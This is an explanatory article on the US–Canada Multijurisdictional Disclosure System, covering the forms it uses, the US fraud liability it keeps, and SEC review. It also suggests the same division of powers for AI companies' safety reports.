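# Accepting Foreign Disclosure Documents While Keeping Domestic Fraud Liability: The US–Canada System and AI Safety Reports

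## How securities disclosure works and what the US–Canada system changed

Under the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System (MJDS), which took effect in July 1991, the United States and Canada each accept certain disclosure documents that companies prepare under the other's rules. An eligible Canadian company can sell shares or bonds to Americans using a document that follows Canadian requirements and is reviewed mainly by Canadian officials. US law on false and misleading statements still applies to what the company tells its American buyers. The United States has thus given up most of its control over what these documents contain, but it can still punish falsehoods in them. Regulators of artificial intelligence could make the same choice about the safety documents that AI companies write.

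### Two rulebooks for one sale

Investors can rarely inspect the businesses whose shares or bonds they buy, so governments require companies to publish information before selling these securities to the public. The main US statute is the Securities Act of 1933. The *Supporting Statement for Form F-10* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, gives the Act two purposes, which are full and fair disclosure about securities offered to the public and the prevention of fraud in their sale. To serve these purposes, the Act requires a company to file a registration statement with the SEC and bars it from selling the securities until the statement takes effect. The core of the statement is the prospectus, which goes to buyers and describes the business, its finances, its risks and the terms of the offer. Companies with publicly traded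 securities then continue to report, mainly through an annual report with audited accounts and management's commentary on them.

Registering securities with the SEC does not mean that the SEC endorses them. Under the SEC's *Form F-10*, the form most Canadian companies use to sell securities through the MJDS, every prospectus must carry a notice that the SEC has neither approved the securities nor ruled on whether the document is accurate. Claiming otherwise is a crime. Investors decide for themselves whether the securities are worth buying, and the law is meant to ensure that the facts they need are available and true.

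A list of required headings cannot cover every important fact about every company, so securities law also relies on the idea of materiality. A fact is material if a reasonable reader would want to know it when deciding what to do. For example, the rules may have no heading for flooded mine shafts, but a mining company still misleads buyers if its prospectus forecasts rising output and omits that its largest shaft has flooded.

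Now suppose this company comes from Ontario and wants to sell new shares in Toronto and New York in the same week. Canada leaves securities regulation to its provinces and territories, so the company deals with the Ontario Securities Commission at home and with the SEC in the United States. Without a special arrangement, it must satisfy two sets of rules and two sets of reviewers. *U.S. Regulation of the International Securities and Derivatives Markets*, a treatise for practicing lawyers by Greene, Beller and colleagues, describes the extra work and delay this causes. The company hires lawyers and accountants in both countries and expands its selling document to include facts its home rules do not require. This takes time, and good market conditions for a particular issue may not last. The SEC's review also generally took much longer than a Canadian one. Canadian companies that qualify for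 a short prospectus at home can expect their regulator to finish its review in three business days.

Many foreign companies found it cheaper to exclude American investors, even those who already owned shares. In a rights offering, for instance, a company gives its existing shareholders the right to buy new shares. *The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System and Other Cross-Border Offerings* (Bloomenthal and Wolff, 1992) cites institutional investors who told the SEC that companies often systematically excluded US holders from such offers for fear of breaking the 1933 Act. The SEC's chairman acknowledged in *Opening Statement by Richard C. Breeden* (1991), given at the meeting that adopted the MJDS, that the cost of complying twice could lead a company to exclude some shareholders. Rules written to protect American investors were therefore preventing some of them from investing on equal terms.

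### Three powers over a document

A country that regulates disclosure exercises three powers, which are easy to confuse because one agency is often involved in all of them.

One of a regulator's powers is to set what a document must contain, including which subjects it covers, which accounting standards apply, and how many years of figures it gives. Countries with similar aims still set different requirements. Canadian rules ordinarily require two years of audited accounts in an annual report, while the SEC requires three from most other foreign companies, according to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017).

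Regulators can also review an individual company's disclosure document, usually before sales begin, and ask for corrections or delay the offer. Because reviewers rely mostly on the document itself, they can notice that a mining company has given no estimate of its reserves, but can seldom tell if an estimate is invented.

The power to punish false statements is usually used later, after someone has relied on the document and the truth has come out. Regulators can then seek penalties, prosecutors can bring charges, and investors can sue for their losses. Antifraud liability, in the broad sense, is legal responsibility for false or misleading statements, whatever rules governed the document's contents. It includes the civil provisions for registered offerings, under which buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

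The same country doesn't have to set the contents of a disclosure document, review it, and punish fraud in it. Setting the contents requires general rules, review requires staff with time to read, and punishment requires investigators and courts with some power over the company. When a company sells securities abroad, the home country's rules shape the document, and the host country accepts it in place of one written to its own rules. The host can leave the contents and review to the home country while keeping its own courts open to anyone the document deceives.

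In 1985, Greene and colleagues recount, the SEC asked for comment on two plans to spare companies the double work. Under a "common prospectus", the participating countries would agree on a single set of requirements. Under a "reciprocal prospectus", each country would accept documents that met the other's requirements, even where these differed from its own. The MJDS mainly follows the reciprocal plan but adds some US requirements. During the negotiations, Canadian authorities also adopted several rules that brought their system closer to the American one, including a requirement that management discuss and analyze the company's results.

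### Who may use the system

The MJDS runs in both directions, so US companies can raise money in Canada with documents written for the SEC. For Canadian companies coming south, the general-purpose form is Form F-10. A company can use it if it meets four main conditions:

- It exists under the laws of Canada or of a Canadian province or territory.
- It is a foreign private issuer, the SEC's term for a non-US company, other than a government, that is not both mainly US-owned and closely tied to the United States.
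- It has reported to a Canadian securities regulator for at least 12 months and is up to date with its obligations.
- It has a public float of at least US$75 million. The float is the market value of its common and similar shares, leaving out those of anyone who holds or controls more than 10 percent.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (2025) sets out the test for foreign private issuer status. A foreign company loses that status only if US residents hold more than half of its voting shares and it also meets at least one of three conditions: most of its directors or most of its executive officers are US citizens or residents, more than half of its assets are in the United States, or its managers run the business mainly from there. A Canadian company with mostly American shareholders can therefore still qualify if its management, assets and head office are in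 Canada.

The SEC's requirements were stricter in 1991. According to Bloomenthal and Wolff, a company originally needed three years of reporting in Canada, a total share value of C$360 million, and a float of C$75 million.

These conditions select companies that Canadian regulators already supervise. A company also cannot use Form F-10 if it has relied on an exemption from Canadian law to avoid preparing an offering document. A host country that relies on a company's home rules needs those rules to actually apply, and outside Canada they sometimes do not. The SEC noted in 2025 that Israel excuses certain companies listed in the United States from some of its reporting duties and lets them report under US law. If the United States then relaxes its requirements because it assumes that Israel is imposing its own, neither country's full rules apply.

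In its 2025 release, the SEC asked for comment on whether to narrow the definition of a foreign private issuer, but it did not seek views on changing the MJDS. It had still not formally proposed a new definition when the law firm Troutman wrote *Foreign Private Issuers*, an alert that followed a rule proposal of May 19, 2026. That summer, another law firm, Torys, reported in *SEC delivers on promise of reforms* (2026) that most of the SEC's latest proposals concerned US domestic companies and that any comparable changes for Canadian companies in the MJDS were still to be determined.

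### What moved to Canada

The US–Canada system moved almost all control over the contents of a Canadian company's US prospectus to Canada. A Canadian company selling securities in the United States files its Canadian prospectus with the SEC on Form F-10. The form adds a cover page, signatures, a few notices, a statement on how far the company protects its directors and officers against legal claims, and exhibits such as the written consent of any engineer or accountant whom the prospectus names as an expert. Under the form, Canadian requirements "as interpreted and applied" by the Canadian regulator govern the rest, so the SEC defers to Canadian readings of Canadian rules as well as to their text. The company may also leave out passages that matter only to Canadian buyers, such as an account of their rights under provincial law.

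Form 40-F serves the same purpose for annual reports. It contains the company's Canadian annual information form, its audited accounts and management's discussion of them, and the company must file it on the day the information is due in Canada. During the year, the company uses Form 6-K to give American investors the news it has already published in Canada, filed with a stock exchange or sent to shareholders.

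The SEC kept some requirements of its own. For about two decades, the most expensive was reconciliation, a restatement showing how the accounts would differ under US accounting principles. This requirement largely disappeared after Canadian public companies began adopting international accounting standards in 2011, because the SEC accepts those standards from foreign private issuers without reconciliation. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US corporate reform law of 2002, Canadian companies filing annual reports in the United States had to include executives' certifications and information on internal controls, auditors' fees and codes of ethics. Their auditors must also meet US standards of independence. Greene and colleagues observe that companies often volunteer material that Canadian rules don't require, such as summary financial tables, because American buyers expect it.

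Most review also moved to Canadian regulators. When a company sells in both countries at once, its final registration statement takes effect as soon as it reaches the SEC, and the US sale can start as soon as the Canadian regulator clears the final prospectus. A company selling only in the United States still names a Canadian regulator as reviewer. It can set its registration to take effect seven days after filing, though the Canadian regulator may examine the document and delay the sale. The SEC normally leaves review to the Canadian regulator, but it may examine any filing and can order a sale to stop. Because registration is usually automatic, an SEC examination would tend to begin when the securities are already on sale. Annual reports are a partial exception because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes them subject to SEC staff review, like those of any other company.

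The change removed most of the duplication for the company. Breeden told the 1991 meeting that a sale in both countries would now be subject to "only one, rather than two, regulatory schemes". That was nearly right about the contents of the disclosure documents and their review.

### What stayed in the United States

But Breeden said a few minutes later that the criminal and civil antifraud protections of US law would remain "fully applicable" to any security offered or traded in the United States under the system. That has not changed. In 2025 the SEC noted that the MJDS involves no deference on enforcement. To use the system, a Canadian company must appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, accept administrative subpoenas through that agent and promise to help SEC staff with their inquiries. The company, its underwriters (the banks that sell the issue) and others whom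 the statute makes responsible can face US liability for a material misstatement or omission.

Keeping US liability also affects what a company must disclose. Canadian law sets the list of required items, but the SEC applies its Rule 408 to Form F-10, so a company must add any further material information needed to keep its required statements from being misleading. The owner of the flooded mine may therefore have to mention the flood even if it has answered every question in the Canadian rules.

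Investors who have the right to sue may still be unable to collect. Every Form F-10 prospectus must warn buyers that US civil liabilities may be harder to enforce because the company is foreign and its directors, experts and much of its property may be outside the United States. In 1991 Breeden pointed to agreements with Canadian authorities for exchanging investigative information and said the system could succeed only if close cooperation in enforcement continued.

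### The same powers over AI safety documents

AI companies have begun to write disclosure documents for more than one government. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models with more computing power than a threshold set by law, may have to produce two kinds. A safety framework explains how the company assesses and limits severe risks across its models. A safety report describes the risks and safeguards of one model; California calls it a transparency report and the European Union calls it a model report. These documents cover danger to the public, whereas a prospectus covers the value of an investment, and officials may rely on them as much as customers do. An authority must still decide what a safety report has to cover, who will examine it and who will penalize a developer that lies in it, and it could give some of those jobs to a foreign counterpart. For example, California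 could accept a report that follows European headings and that European officials have read, and still fine the developer for misstating the result of a safety test.

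## The view that accepted documents should stay under the host country's fraud law

Supporters of the division of powers in the MJDS argue that a host country can accept a prospectus that follows another country's headings and still keep its own remedies for fraud. Their reason is that foreign headings do American investors little harm, while a deceptive prospectus can lose them a great deal of money.

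### The SEC's case in 1991

The SEC gave its reasons in a release published in the same issue of the Federal Register as *Sunshine Act Meetings* (1991). It found Canadian documents "fully adequate for the protection of U.S. investors" and noted that each country would keep its fraud liability and its power to halt an offering.

The argument begins with the shared purpose of US and Canadian disclosure rules. Breeden acknowledged that the requirements differed in detail, but he said both systems aimed to give investors enough information for an informed decision. He also pointed to Canada's developed markets, its strong regulatory tradition and the quality of its accounting and auditing standards. If two sets of rules serve the same purpose about equally well, an investor loses little when a company follows one instead of the other. A buyer who receives two years of audited accounts rather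 than three knows less about the company's past, but can see that the third year is missing and can offer a lower price or buy something else.

A false statement gives the buyer no such chance. If the Ontario mining company reports output from a shaft that has flooded, Americans overpay for its shares whether Canadian or American rules required the figure. The SEC left this half of the argument largely unstated, perhaps because nobody disputed it. The argument also explains why keeping US fraud law need not bring back the duplicate work that the MJDS removed. Both countries forbid the falsehood, so the company can comply with both countries' fraud laws by telling the truth in the document it has already written, without preparing a second one.

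In practice, fraud law is harder to separate from the contents of documents. The SEC observed in its Federal Register release that companies tended to give investors the same information in every market "due to liability concerns", even where local rules required less. Fear of American lawsuits therefore affects what companies disclose even when American rules no longer govern the contents. This reassured the SEC, since liability would keep some pressure on companies after its own list of headings no longer applied. It also meant that US law would still impose some costs on Canadian companies, though lower ones than before.

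The SEC also relied on company size, reserving its general-purpose form for companies with a large market following, whose share prices it expected to reflect all public information. Investors in such a company can often fill a gap in the prospectus from earlier reports or analysts' research. But a false figure in the prospectus also distorts the research and the share price, so even a buyer who never opens the prospectus can lose money.

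Breeden did not claim that every difference in contents was harmless. The same business could report different earnings under Canadian and US accounting principles, and share buyers compare companies by earnings and growth prospects. The SEC therefore kept the reconciliation requirement for ordinary share offerings and dropped it for investment-grade debt, whose buyers need the comparison less. It planned to end the requirement in July 1993 but did not. An honest figure can mislead readers who are used to a different measure, so a host country has to check item by item whether a difference is harmless.

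Finally, the SEC needed a way to enforce the fraud law it had kept. The records and witnesses in a Canadian fraud are mostly in Canada, beyond the ordinary reach of an American agency. Breeden therefore called the information-sharing agreements with Canadian authorities "just as important" as the antifraud protections. More than half of the 463 foreign companies then filing periodic reports with the SEC were Canadian, and Canadian private companies had offered Americans about $11.9 billion of securities in 1989 and 1990.

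### The US provisions that still apply

Liability for misstatements and omissions in accepted documents comes mainly from five provisions. Sections 11, 12(a)(2) and 17(a) belong to the Securities Act of 1933, which governs the sale of new securities. Rule 10b-5 and section 18 come under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs later trading and companies' regular reports. Comerford and Lando (2016) stress in *Raising Capital in the United States*, a guide to the MJDS from the law firm Osler, that a Canadian prospectus carries the same liability for material misstatements and omissions as any other registered prospectus. The same provisions apply when the alleged fault is an omission that the foreign rules allowed, but those cases are harder for courts to decide.

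| Provision | Who can bring a case | Against whom | State of mind | What they can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 | Buyers of securities sold under the registration statement | The company, signers, directors, underwriters, selling holders and named experts | Buyers prove none; everyone but the company can show due care | The fall from the price paid, counting no more than the offering price |
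| Section 12(a)(2) | Buyers in the offering | The seller | Buyers prove none; the seller can show reasonable care | The price with interest, in exchange for the security, or damages if the buyer has sold it |
| Section 17(a) | The SEC; prosecutors if the breach was willful | Anyone who deceives in an offer or sale | Scienter for a scheme to defraud; negligence for most other breaches | Penalties, surrender of profits and court orders; fines or prison in criminal cases |
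| Rule 10b-5 | Buyers, sellers and the SEC; prosecutors if the breach was willful | In private suits, mainly whoever made the statement | Scienter | Losses the fraud caused; penalties in government cases |
| Section 18 | Buyers and sellers who relied on a filed report | Whoever made the statement or caused it | Plaintiffs prove none; defendants can show good faith and ignorance | Losses that the reliance caused |

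A Canadian company has most reason to fear Section 11, which covers the registration statement, including the prospectus, as it stood when it took effect. Buyers don't have to show that the company was careless, let alone that it meant to deceive them, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it took care. It can still argue that the statement was true, that any error was too minor to matter, or that the buyer already knew the facts.

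Directors, underwriters and the other individuals and firms in the table have a "due diligence" defense, which varies by part of the document. For the description of the business, for example, a director must have investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the text. For a passage that rests on an expert's authority, such as an engineer's estimate of ore reserves, a director who is not the expert needs only to have had no reasonable ground to think it false. The standard of reasonableness is how a prudent person would manage their own property.

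Congress, the SEC and the courts have not set a list of sufficient steps, so underwriters follow custom. According to Comerford and Lando, they question the company's managers, read its documents and obtain a comfort letter from its accountants. In an MJDS offering they also expect letters from both Canadian and US lawyers on whether the prospectus contains material errors or omissions. The threat of liability therefore leads underwriters to check a prospectus that the SEC will not normally review. It also means the MJDS did not remove the cost of having American lawyers work on a document written to Canadian rules.

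A company may not be able to pay damages on its directors' behalf, because the SEC considers a company's promise to cover its directors' liabilities under the Securities Act to be against public policy and unenforceable. Canadian law did not require companies to describe such promises when the system began, so the SEC added that requirement to most of its MJDS forms.

Buyers suing under section 11 usually don't have to show that they read the prospectus. But they must prove that they relied on the false statement if they bought after the company published an earnings statement covering at least 12 months from the date the registration took effect. By then, the market has newer information. A company's next annual report can often serve as the earnings statement, provided that the company circulates it and it covers those 12 months.

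Section 12(a)(2) makes sellers liable for false statements made aloud as well as those in the prospectus. A seller avoids liability by proving that it did not know of the falsehood and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. Some courts have allowed claims against people who were not strictly the buyer's seller. Judges look at what the buyer had learned by the time they decided to invest. Canadian buyers may withdraw for two business days after receiving the final prospectus, so they can still act on a correction that first appears there. Americans have no such right, so the underwriters must get any correction to them before they commit to buy, even though both groups will eventually receive much the same document.

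Section 17(a) is the government's counterpart. Most courts do not let investors sue under it. To enforce its first part, which forbids schemes to defraud, the SEC must prove scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. The other two parts forbid obtaining money through a material misstatement and engaging in practices that operate as a fraud on buyers. The Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that negligence is enough under these two parts, so the SEC can act over a carelessly prepared prospectus without proving what anyone knew.

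Rule 10b-5 covers the widest range of statements, including press releases and interim reports as well as the prospectus, but both investors and the government must prove scienter. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs can sue a person or company as the maker of a false statement only if it had ultimate authority over the statement, which protects many advisers who helped write it. A 2010 decision limited the rule to transactions in securities listed on US exchanges and other transactions that take place in the United States, so someone who buys the mining company's shares in Toronto will normally have to rely on Canadian law. Each country's fraud law therefore mainly protects people who buy in its own market, as supporters of host-country liability want.

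Section 18 is narrower because it applies only to documents that a company has formally filed with the SEC. According to the SEC's Federal Register release, it covers the annual reports that Canadian companies file on Form 40-F but not the news they supply on Form 6-K during the year, although Rule 10b-5 still covers that news. A plaintiff under section 18 must have relied on the false statement itself and traded at a price that it affected. To avoid liability, the defendant must then prove that it acted in good faith and did not know the statement was false.

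### What a misleading prospectus could cost

Suppose the Ontario mining company sells 5 million shares in the United States at $20 each. Its Canadian prospectus forecasts rising output and omits the flooded shaft. The truth comes out, and the shares are trading at $12 on the day the buyers sue under section 11. If the buyers still hold all their shares, damages start at:

5,000,000 × ($20 − $12) = $40 million

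The buyers do not have to prove that the flood caused the fall. Under the statute, the defendants owe damages for the whole fall, minus any part they prove had other causes. If they show that a drop in the price of copper accounts for $3 of the $8, the damages are $25 million. If they cannot separate the effect of the copper price from that of the flood, they owe the full $40 million.

The sum also depends on when each buyer sells and at what price. A buyer who sold at $15 before the lawsuit recovers $5 a share, and one who sells at $16 while the case is pending recovers $4. But a buyer who waits and sells at $9 recovers only $8, because a further fall in price after the filing date does not increase the claim.

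People who bought these shares later on the stock exchange can also sue, but their claims are weaker. Someone who paid $23 is treated as having paid the $20 offering price. Later buyers must also show that their shares came from this offering, which is difficult for an established company because its new shares trade alongside identical old ones. The full $40 million is therefore most realistic if the original buyers keep their shares.

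The company owes the money even if its managers believed that the shaft was dry. The directors and underwriters owe it too unless they can prove due diligence, though the law normally limits an underwriter's share to the total price of the securities it underwrote. Under Rule 10b-5, the same investors would have to prove that someone responsible for the forecast knew of the flood or, in most courts, recklessly ignored it. They would also have to prove that the deception caused their loss. A host country that kept only a rule against intentional fraud would therefore leave buyers without compensation for a prospectus that was false through carelessness or honest error.

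### Reaching a company in Canada

Before a court can award damages, investors must bring the company into the case, which normally requires formally delivering the legal papers to it. With most MJDS forms, the company also files Form F-X, on which it appoints a US agent in advance to receive legal papers and promises to help the SEC. An investor's lawyer can then deliver a complaint in New York instead of arranging delivery in Ontario.

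A company cannot end these commitments simply by leaving the US market. If its agent resigns, the company must appoint another, and for companies using Form F-10 or Form 40-F this duty lasts for six years after they stop filing reports with the SEC. Many frauds come to light only after a company runs into trouble, when it may have stopped reporting. A Canadian trustee acting for bondholders must also file the form and keep an agent for as long as any of the bonds remain unpaid. In 1991 the SEC excused companies making rights offerings, so the system gave the least protection to buyers who were already shareholders.

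Form F-X helps to start a case but does not help to collect money across the border. The prospectus warning about enforcing US liabilities lets buyers weigh this risk when they decide what to pay. It is also an admission that a right to sue a foreign company may be worth less than the same right against a domestic one. This is why Breeden put so much weight on cooperation between regulators, who can seek evidence through official channels that private investors cannot use.

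### Breaking one country's rules can break the other's

A host country that kept only its fraud law could not act against a company that ignored its home country's disclosure rules without saying anything false or misleading. The United States and Canada closed this gap by treating each other's requirements, to some degree, as their own.

Companies had worried that an American court would call a Canadian prospectus misleading just because it lacked an item on the SEC's ordinary forms. The SEC replied in its Federal Register release that it was in essence adopting the Canadian requirements, as though it had written them into the MJDS forms. A company that follows the Canadian rules in good faith, as Canadian authorities interpret them, has therefore met the US disclosure requirements too. The SEC added that an investor could still bring a fraud claim over an omission that made the document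 misleading.

The same reasoning can count against a company. If it leaves out something the Canadian rules require, it breaks both a Canadian rule and an identical SEC rule. The SEC can then act on the omission without proving that the document deceived anyone. The breach does not automatically bar the company from using the MJDS for that sale or report, so a small error need not force it to start again on American forms.

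Canadian regulators take a similar approach to American companies that sell securities in Canada. The British Columbia Securities Commission publishes their policy on the system, Companion Policy 71-101CP, as *The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System* (1998). A company using the system in Canada must comply fully with the US requirements that apply to it. If it doesn't, Canadian regulators may, "depending upon the circumstances", treat it as having broken an equivalent Canadian requirement.

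The Canadian position is more cautious than the SEC's. The SEC wrote that a company in breach "will have violated" an identical US requirement, whereas the Canadian regulators left themselves a choice and referred to equivalent rules. An American company that omits an item with no Canadian counterpart would have a stronger argument that it has broken only US law.

The Canadian version's general duty to be truthful is at least as demanding. The BCSC policy states explicitly that the MJDS does not change the liability provisions of Canadian securities law, and regulators can still stop a sale or refuse to clear a prospectus. US rules determine the form and most of the contents of an American company's prospectus, but the company must still meet Canada's broad standard of "full, true and plain disclosure" of all material facts about the securities, which requires completeness as well as truth.

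Borrowing another country's rules in this way makes some cases harder for the regulator to bring. To bring a case over a missing item, SEC staff would have to know what Canadian law required at the time. Since the SEC has agreed to follow Canadian interpretations, they might also need the Canadian regulator's view of whether the company had broken the rule. A case about an invented ore reserve doesn't have this problem, because the SEC can check the statement against the facts.

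### The same division in other arrangements

The SEC has made similar choices in several other areas, although the amount of liability it keeps varies. While it was completing the MJDS, it also proposed exemptions to let companies from any foreign country include American shareholders in a rights offering, an exchange offer or a merger. These became Rules 801 and 802. The 1991 version that Bloomenthal and Wolff describe would have let a company offer up to $5 million of securities in the United States without registering them. The final rules, in force since January 2000, replaced this limit with a requirement that Americans hold no more than 10 percent of the securities concerned.

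Under a note to the final rules, both exemptions apply only to the registration requirement, and the antifraud and civil liability provisions remain in place. But section 11 liability depends on a registration statement, which an exempt offering doesn't have. If the mining company used Rule 801 to offer new shares to its American shareholders, it would still be liable for any fraud, but those shareholders would lose the claim that produced the $40 million in the example above. The SEC accepted this weaker protection because a small group of American shareholders would otherwise probably be excluded or get a worse deal. Some foreign bidders had been paying Americans only in cash, and some companies making rights offerings had given them less than their rights were worth.

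In 2007 the SEC made a narrower concession, limited to the accounts, when it stopped requiring foreign companies that use international standards to reconcile their figures to US standards. This affected how companies measure their profits and assets, but the accounts are still part of a registration statement or annual report, so false figures in them bring the same liability as before.

Greene and colleagues see this decision as part of a move away from the approach behind the MJDS, which they call an outlier in SEC policy. The SEC had already rewritten its main annual report form for foreign companies around international disclosure standards in 1999. It has preferred to hold all foreign companies to one set of requirements rather than accept each country's own. In 1998 it proposed a broad reform of securities offerings that would probably have ended the MJDS, but it dropped that part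 of the plan, partly because Canadian regulators, companies and lawyers' groups objected. None of these changes loosened the fraud law.

The rules for security-based swaps separate conduct from fraud most explicitly. These swaps are contracts whose value depends on a single security or loan, or on a small group of them. Under the SEC's Rule 3a71-6, a foreign dealer can meet many US requirements by following comparable rules at home, an arrangement called substituted compliance. The part of the rule on dealers' business conduct excludes the antifraud provisions by name, so a dealer cannot satisfy them by obeying foreign law. Before allowing any substitution, the SEC must have an agreement with the foreign authority on supervision and enforcement. Breeden described the same combination in 1991, but cooperation is now a formal condition.

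Australia and New Zealand divide responsibility between home and host country less sharply than the MJDS does. Since 2008 a company from either country has been able to offer securities in both with one disclosure document that follows its home law. An Australian company must warn New Zealand investors that Australian law mainly governs the offer and the document, and that their rights, remedies and compensation may differ from those for New Zealand products. Regulators in both countries have enforcement responsibilities, and a New Zealander can complain to the New Zealand authority. The host country therefore keeps a role in enforcement but, unlike a host country under the MJDS, does not promise its investors the full set of domestic remedies.

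The most ambitious American proposal was *A Blueprint for Cross-Border Access to U.S. Investors* (2007), by two SEC officials, Ethiopis Tafara and Robert Peterson. It would have let foreign stock exchanges and brokers deal with American investors without registering with the SEC, provided that their home countries had comparable rules and supervision. An exchange or broker would apply to the SEC, which would compare the two systems, hold talks with the home regulator and invite public comment. The applicant would have to accept US jurisdiction over fraud and agree to receive legal papers in the United States. The SEC would thus have given up far more day-to-day control than it did under the MJDS, while keeping the same authority over fraud.

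In 2008 the SEC signed an arrangement of this kind with Australia for exchanges and brokers. It also announced a timetable for talks with Canadian regulators, but when Greene and colleagues wrote their account, the two sides had not even signed an agreement on how to conduct the talks. Greene and colleagues attribute the loss of momentum to the financial crisis and the departure of Christopher Cox, the SEC chairman who had supported the idea.

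## The view that the host must also review filings and set some content

Fraud liability takes effect only after someone has bought a security, lost money and found out why, which critics of the MJDS approach think is too late. They want the host country to review foreign documents before its investors rely on them, and to require some content of its own. SEC accounting staff leaned toward this view in 1996, a 1998 SEC proposal would have gone further, and Congress wrote part of the idea into law in 2002.

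Suppose a reviewer reads the Ontario mining company's prospectus before the sale and asks which shafts will supply the extra output. A careless but honest company will discover its mistake and correct it, and buyers will pay a fair price. If nobody asks until the share price has fallen, the buyers can sue, but the company may already have spent their money and have too little left to pay a judgment. Reviewers can seldom spot an invented figure, so the case for review is stronger for careless errors and omissions than for fabrication.

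Some defects in filings never reach a court. A company can leave out a required table or miscalculate a figure without costing any one buyer enough to justify a lawsuit. If no official reads the filings, such errors can continue for years. The host also depends on disclosure rules that another country can change without the host's consent.

### How the SEC decides whether to read a prospectus

The SEC set its standard for review in the release that adopted the MJDS. As Greene and colleagues quote it, staff will generally give filings "no review" status unless they have "reason to believe there is a problem" with the filing or the offering. Rule 467 under the Securities Act governs the timing. A sale in both countries usually goes as follows:

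1. The company files a preliminary prospectus with its Canadian regulator. If it wants to use this version to market the securities to Americans, it also files it with the SEC on a Form F-10 marked as preliminary, which keeps the registration from taking effect.
2. Canadian staff review the prospectus, the company answers their comments, and the regulator clears the final version.
3. The company files the final version with the SEC. The registration takes effect at once, without any special notice that Canada has finished.
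4. If SEC staff later suspect a problem, they can examine the filing, and the SEC can issue a stop order under section 8(d) of the Act. This suspends the registration and halts further sales.

A stop order does not reverse sales that have already taken place. Underwriters often find buyers for a whole issue before the company files its final prospectus, so there may be few sales left to stop.

The critics' best argument concerns the fourth step. A standard that lets staff review a filing when they suspect a defect does little to uncover defects that nobody suspects. Staff who do not read a prospectus have to learn of a problem some other way, perhaps from a complaint, a news report or a Canadian official, and such warnings are most likely to come once the damage is visible.

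Canadian review also has gaps. Under the "shelf" procedure, a company clears a base prospectus and then sells securities in portions as market conditions allow. It gives the terms of each portion in a supplement, which Canadian regulators do not clear in advance, so an American buyer may rely on a supplement that no official in either country has read. New Brunswick, Prince Edward Island, Newfoundland, Yukon and the Northwest Territories declined to act as reviewers for sales made only in the United States. Most companies making such sales use Ontario, Quebec, Alberta or British Columbia, so in practice the SEC relies on four regulators.

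### The three-year review of annual reports

For annual reports, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires SEC staff to review each company's disclosures at least once every three years. In an ordinary review, the staff send the company a comment letter with questions about its report. The company then explains what it reported, amends the report or promises to change the next one.

The review workload is modest. The SEC's *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (2025) counts 146 companies that filed annual reports on Form 40-F for fiscal year 2023, compared with 967 foreign companies that used the ordinary Form 20-F. Reviewing all 146 once every three years means about 49 reviews a year.

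These reviews also affect part of what later buyers see, because a Canadian short-form prospectus incorporates the company's annual filings by reference. A correction to an annual report therefore carries into the next prospectus. But the SEC may have last reviewed the company almost three years before a sale, and a review of last year's report cannot reveal that a mine shaft flooded last month. The three-year cycle is better at finding persistent faults, such as a wrong accounting method, than new events.

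### The informal check of 1996

There is one piece of direct evidence on what happens when a host stops reviewing filings. According to Greene and colleagues, an SEC accounting staff member disclosed in 1996 that the staff had informally reviewed selected MJDS filings. Some companies had left out the required reconciliation to US accounting principles or made significant errors in it. Others had not met technical requirements of the system.

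The official warned that the SEC might start to review MJDS filings, either alongside the Canadian regulator or in its place. Annual reports were the most likely targets, but the warning also covered registration statements for new offerings. The SEC did not review the filings until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required it to. Greene and colleagues suggest that the staff may have wanted to frighten companies into compliance without undermining a central feature of the system. They do not mention any later check on whether the warning worked.

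Critics take the episode as evidence that liability did not keep the filings accurate. The companies faced American lawsuits over their reconciliations throughout those five years, and some still got them wrong or omitted them. But the check was informal and covered only selected filings, so it doesn't provide an error rate for all MJDS filings or a comparison with companies whose filings the SEC did review.

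It also tested an American requirement, the conversion of accounts into US accounting principles. A Canadian official reviewing a prospectus under Canadian rules had little reason to check that conversion, and the SEC, which did have a reason, was not reviewing it. The faults are therefore weak evidence of how well Canadian staff reviewed the Canadian parts. Few companies still prepare these reconciliations, so this particular fault has largely disappeared.

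### The content that the United States added back

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also reversed some of the original deference on contents. Besides the executives' certifications and the information on internal controls, auditors' fees and ethics codes, the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*, as it stood in 2017, lists further items that Form 40-F requires whether or not Canadian rules do:

- a report on the company's disclosure controls;
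- an auditor's opinion on its internal control over financial reporting, if the company is large enough;
- a statement on whether the board's audit committee includes a financial expert;
- arrangements that could affect the company's finances but do not appear on its balance sheet, and a table of its contractual obligations.

An "emerging growth company", a US category for newer companies below a revenue limit, may put off the auditor's opinion on internal control.

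Many of these items concern how a company produces its figures and who is responsible for them, which makes fraud law easier to apply. An executive who has signed a certificate cannot easily deny involvement in the report, and a record of the company's controls helps investigators find where an error arose. A host that requires a few such items can strengthen its liability rules without rewriting the rest of the document.

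The additions also affect prospectuses. Form F-10 does not require most of this material, but Greene and colleagues warn that a company may need to update it when selling new securities, because a court could treat the American items as a sign of what complete disclosure includes. Because of the host's fraud law, companies may therefore need to include content in one document that the host required only in another.

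Congress has since added a reporting requirement. When the MJDS began, the SEC exempted Canadian foreign private issuers from the rule that makes a company's insiders report their dealings in its shares. According to *SEC Adopts Rules Implementing Section 16(a) Reporting for Foreign Private Issuers* (2026), a new statute ended that exemption for directors and officers of foreign companies with registered shares, who have had to report their holdings and trades since March 18, 2026. The SEC soon softened the change with an order of March 5, which, according to Becker's *SEC Adopts Final Rules for HIFA Act*, exempts some directors and officers if they already report under "substantially similar" rules at home and meet other conditions.

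Some Canadian companies may soon have to pay for an auditor's opinion on internal control that American competitors of the same size no longer need. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to excuse many more domestic companies from this requirement. According to Torys' *SEC proposes major reforms impacting US domestic reporting issuers* (2026), the plan would leave the Sarbanes-Oxley duties of foreign private issuers, including those in the MJDS, largely unchanged.

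### When Canada relaxed its own rules

A host that relies on foreign rules has to decide what to do when those rules change. The SEC faced this question after December 2015, when Canada stopped reviewing certain rights offerings in advance.

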